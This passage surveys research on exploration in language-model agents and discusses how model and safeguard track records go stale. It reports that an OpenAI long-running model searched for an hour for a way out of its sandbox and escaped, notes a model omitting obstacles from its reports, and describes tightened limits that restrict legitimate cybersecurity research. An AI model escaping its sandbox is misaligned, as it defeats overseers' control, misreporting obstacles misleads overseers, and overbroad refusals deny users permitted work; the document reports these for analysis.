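A language model acting as an agent also has to choose between familiar and unfamiliar actions during a task. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Krishnamurthy and colleagues as evidence that such agents do not explore reliably without substantial help. Its experiments show that ordinary reinforcement learning can greatly improve an agent's first attempt without making further attempts much more useful.

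Researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on tasks that included Minesweeper. RLOO, a standard training method, raised the model's first-attempt success rate from 4.5% to 48.8%. With three attempts, the trained model's success rate rose only to 51.6%. If each attempt had an independent 48.8% chance of success, at least one of the three would succeed 87% of the time. Some of this gap arises because some boards are harder than others, but a lack of variety among the model's attempts probably contributes too.

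Their alternative, LaMer, trains the model on up to three consecutive attempts at the same task. After each attempt the model writes a reflection, which it can read during the next one. Attempt n then earns credit for later successes as well as its own:

G_n = g_n + Σ γ^(m−n) · g_m, summed over later attempts m

Here g_n is the reward from attempt n, and γ is the discount on later attempts, which was set to 0.6. Suppose a familiar approach succeeds 30% of the time, while probing succeeds only 10% of the time but raises the next attempt's chance of success to 80%. With two attempts, the familiar approach has an expected value of 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.43, while probing first has an expected value of 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.53. If γ were 0, the values would be 0.3 and 0.1, and training would discourage probing.

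Jiang and colleagues used 24 attempts per update for both LaMer and standard reinforcement learning, with LaMer's attempts arranged in eight groups of three and the others kept separate. LaMer's success rates were higher by 11 percentage points on Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on Webshop (a simulated online shop). Its attempts were also more varied in Minesweeper.

In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured exploration separately from success. They placed agents in three simulated environments for up to 100 steps, with no task except to find out as much as possible. Each agent's score was the share of predefined checkpoints, such as important objects and locations, that it discovered. The models included small open models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5.

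Agents trained only to complete tasks often stopped exploring early or kept returning to familiar states. Ye and colleagues then alternated between rewarding task success and rewarding exploration, which increased coverage and improved later performance on tasks. To compare how useful each agent's discoveries were, separately from how well the agent could use them, they gave each agent's notes to the same model, which then attempted the tasks.

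Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, found that making individual actions more random often isn't enough for effective exploration. For example, an agent controlling a phone may tap different points on the same button with the same result. Their method makes the model write a short strategy before it acts, adds randomness to the choice of strategy, and sometimes shows the model earlier strategies for the same task.

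In their coding experiment, the original model solved 69% of problems at least once in 2,048 attempts. With a single attempt per problem, the best standard training method reached a 64% success rate, while their method reached 73%. The model trained with their method therefore solved some problems that the original never solved.

These experiments show that training can change how much an agent explores, but most of the training results come from small models. OpenAI's long-running model spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox, so newer agents may give up less easily. However, persistently searching for a way to finish a task is different from exploring an environment to learn about it.

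### Greedy choice, habit or ambiguity aversion

Like Rothschild's seller, a language-model agent can stick to familiar actions without being averse to ambiguity. It may choose greedily, ignoring what it could learn from trying something else, or it may have formed a habit in training. Szot and colleagues explain that a pretrained model concentrates on a few likely outputs, and that reinforcement learning mostly refines behaviour the model already produces. If the model almost never tries an alternative, training has little chance to reward it.

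An experiment with two decisions could help separate these explanations. In the first, the agent chooses once among A, B and C from the earlier coin-toss example, with no information about which of B and C works 80% of the time and which works 30%. A sufficiently ambiguity-averse agent will choose A, but an expected-utility agent won't, because whatever it believes, it values at least one of B and C at 0.55 or more.

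The second decision removes the ambiguity but makes learning useful. The agent has 100 rounds, A again works 50% of the time, and a fair coin has determined whether B works 20% or 70% of the time. Trying B for 20 rounds and then using the better action gives about 57 successes on average, compared with 50 from always using A. But B's expected success rate is initially 45%, below A's 50%, so a greedy agent always chooses A.

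| Agent | One round, unknown odds | 100 rounds, known odds |
|---|---|---|
| plans ahead, not ambiguity-averse | B or C | tries B |
| greedy, not ambiguity-averse | B or C | stays with A |
| plans ahead, strongly ambiguity-averse | A | tries B |
| has a habit of choosing A | A | stays with A |

An agent that is both greedy and strongly ambiguity-averse would make the same choices as one that habitually chooses A, the action with known odds. If the habit is tied to a familiar name, such as that of a common software tool, swapping the actions' names would distinguish the two agents, because only the habitual one would switch to the action with unknown odds.

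The experimenter should also prevent the agent from choosing between B and C by coin toss, because that would remove the ambiguity. Ellsberg's urn is probably in language models' training data, so the experiment should use an unfamiliar story and several wordings. The second decision resembles the one in Banovetz's bandit experiment, in which people explored too little even without ambiguity.

### Records that go out of date

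A model's record can become misleading even if the model stays the same, because people may start using it differently. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. It gave no figures, so the size of any effect on the model's performance can only be inferred.

Suppose a model answers 95% of work questions well but only 70% of personal ones. If personal questions rise from 5% to 20% of all questions, the share of good answers falls from about 94% to 90%. A developer who looks only at the average over the whole period will underestimate the fall, and one who tests only work questions will miss it.

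A safeguard's track record can also go out of date. OpenAI's sandbox had contained earlier models partly because they stopped trying when it blocked them. That record was little evidence of whether the sandbox would contain a more persistent model, which escaped after an hour. OpenAI observed this directly, but it is a single case.

Change affects used and unused options differently. Regular use keeps adding to a deployed model's record, at least for the behaviour its developer measures, while test results for a withheld model get older. Similarly, suppose a doctor tried B two years ago and found that it worked for 40% of patients. If that rate can change by up to one percentage point a month, it could now be anywhere from 16% to 64%. An optimistic doctor has a new reason to try B, because it might now be better than A, but a maxmin doctor has even less reason to try it, because its worst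 case has fallen.

### Small losses that add up

A developer that compares each new model only with the previous one can accept a series of small losses that it would have rejected as a single change. Moving baselines in policy training can cause the same problem.

Small losses are also harder to detect. Suppose a model follows an instruction in 95% of tests, and each of five updates lowers this by one percentage point. A developer would need about 8,200 test cases per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the first drop at the usual 5% significance level, but only about 430 per version to have the same chance of detecting the full drop from 95% to 90%. Testing each new model against a much older one can therefore reveal a decline that comparisons between successive versions miss.

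OpenAI's reports provide some evidence of the conditions for this kind of drift. The changes in the GPT-4o update looked good individually but may have caused sycophancy together, although this happened within one update. OpenAI reported a decline between two releases, with GPT-6.2 Astra omitting obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra. Any accumulation of such losses over many releases is still an inference. OpenAI also used different baselines, comparing GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol but GPT-6.1 Terra with GPT-5.6 Terra. Measuring long-run change would require running the same tests on every version.

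### Keeping a worse default

Withholding a new model leaves users with the old one, which may be worse for them. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks, so cancelling it probably kept some users from completing useful work. None of the reports on the cancellation measures this loss.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. This gives some idea of what a newer model could offer, but the figures are OpenAI's own and do not show how useful the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra would have been. The cancellation delayed a better model but did not create a certainty trap, because OpenAI kept developing and testing models from the same base. The evidence for such traps comes from theory and bandit experiments rather than from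 these releases.

Restrictions within a model can have a similar effect. OpenAI tightened GPT-6.2 Astra's default limits on cybersecurity help because the model was better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Infobae reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits restrict some legitimate research, and that GPT-6.2 Astra is less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cybersecurity tasks.

How quickly a developer can correct excessive caution depends on the feedback it gets. OpenAI described its first safeguards for the long-running model as "deliberately conservative" and has since adjusted them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. When the monitor pauses a session, the user can check it and let the work continue, so the developer can learn which pauses were mistaken. A refusal provides less information because the developer can't observe whether the help would have caused harm.
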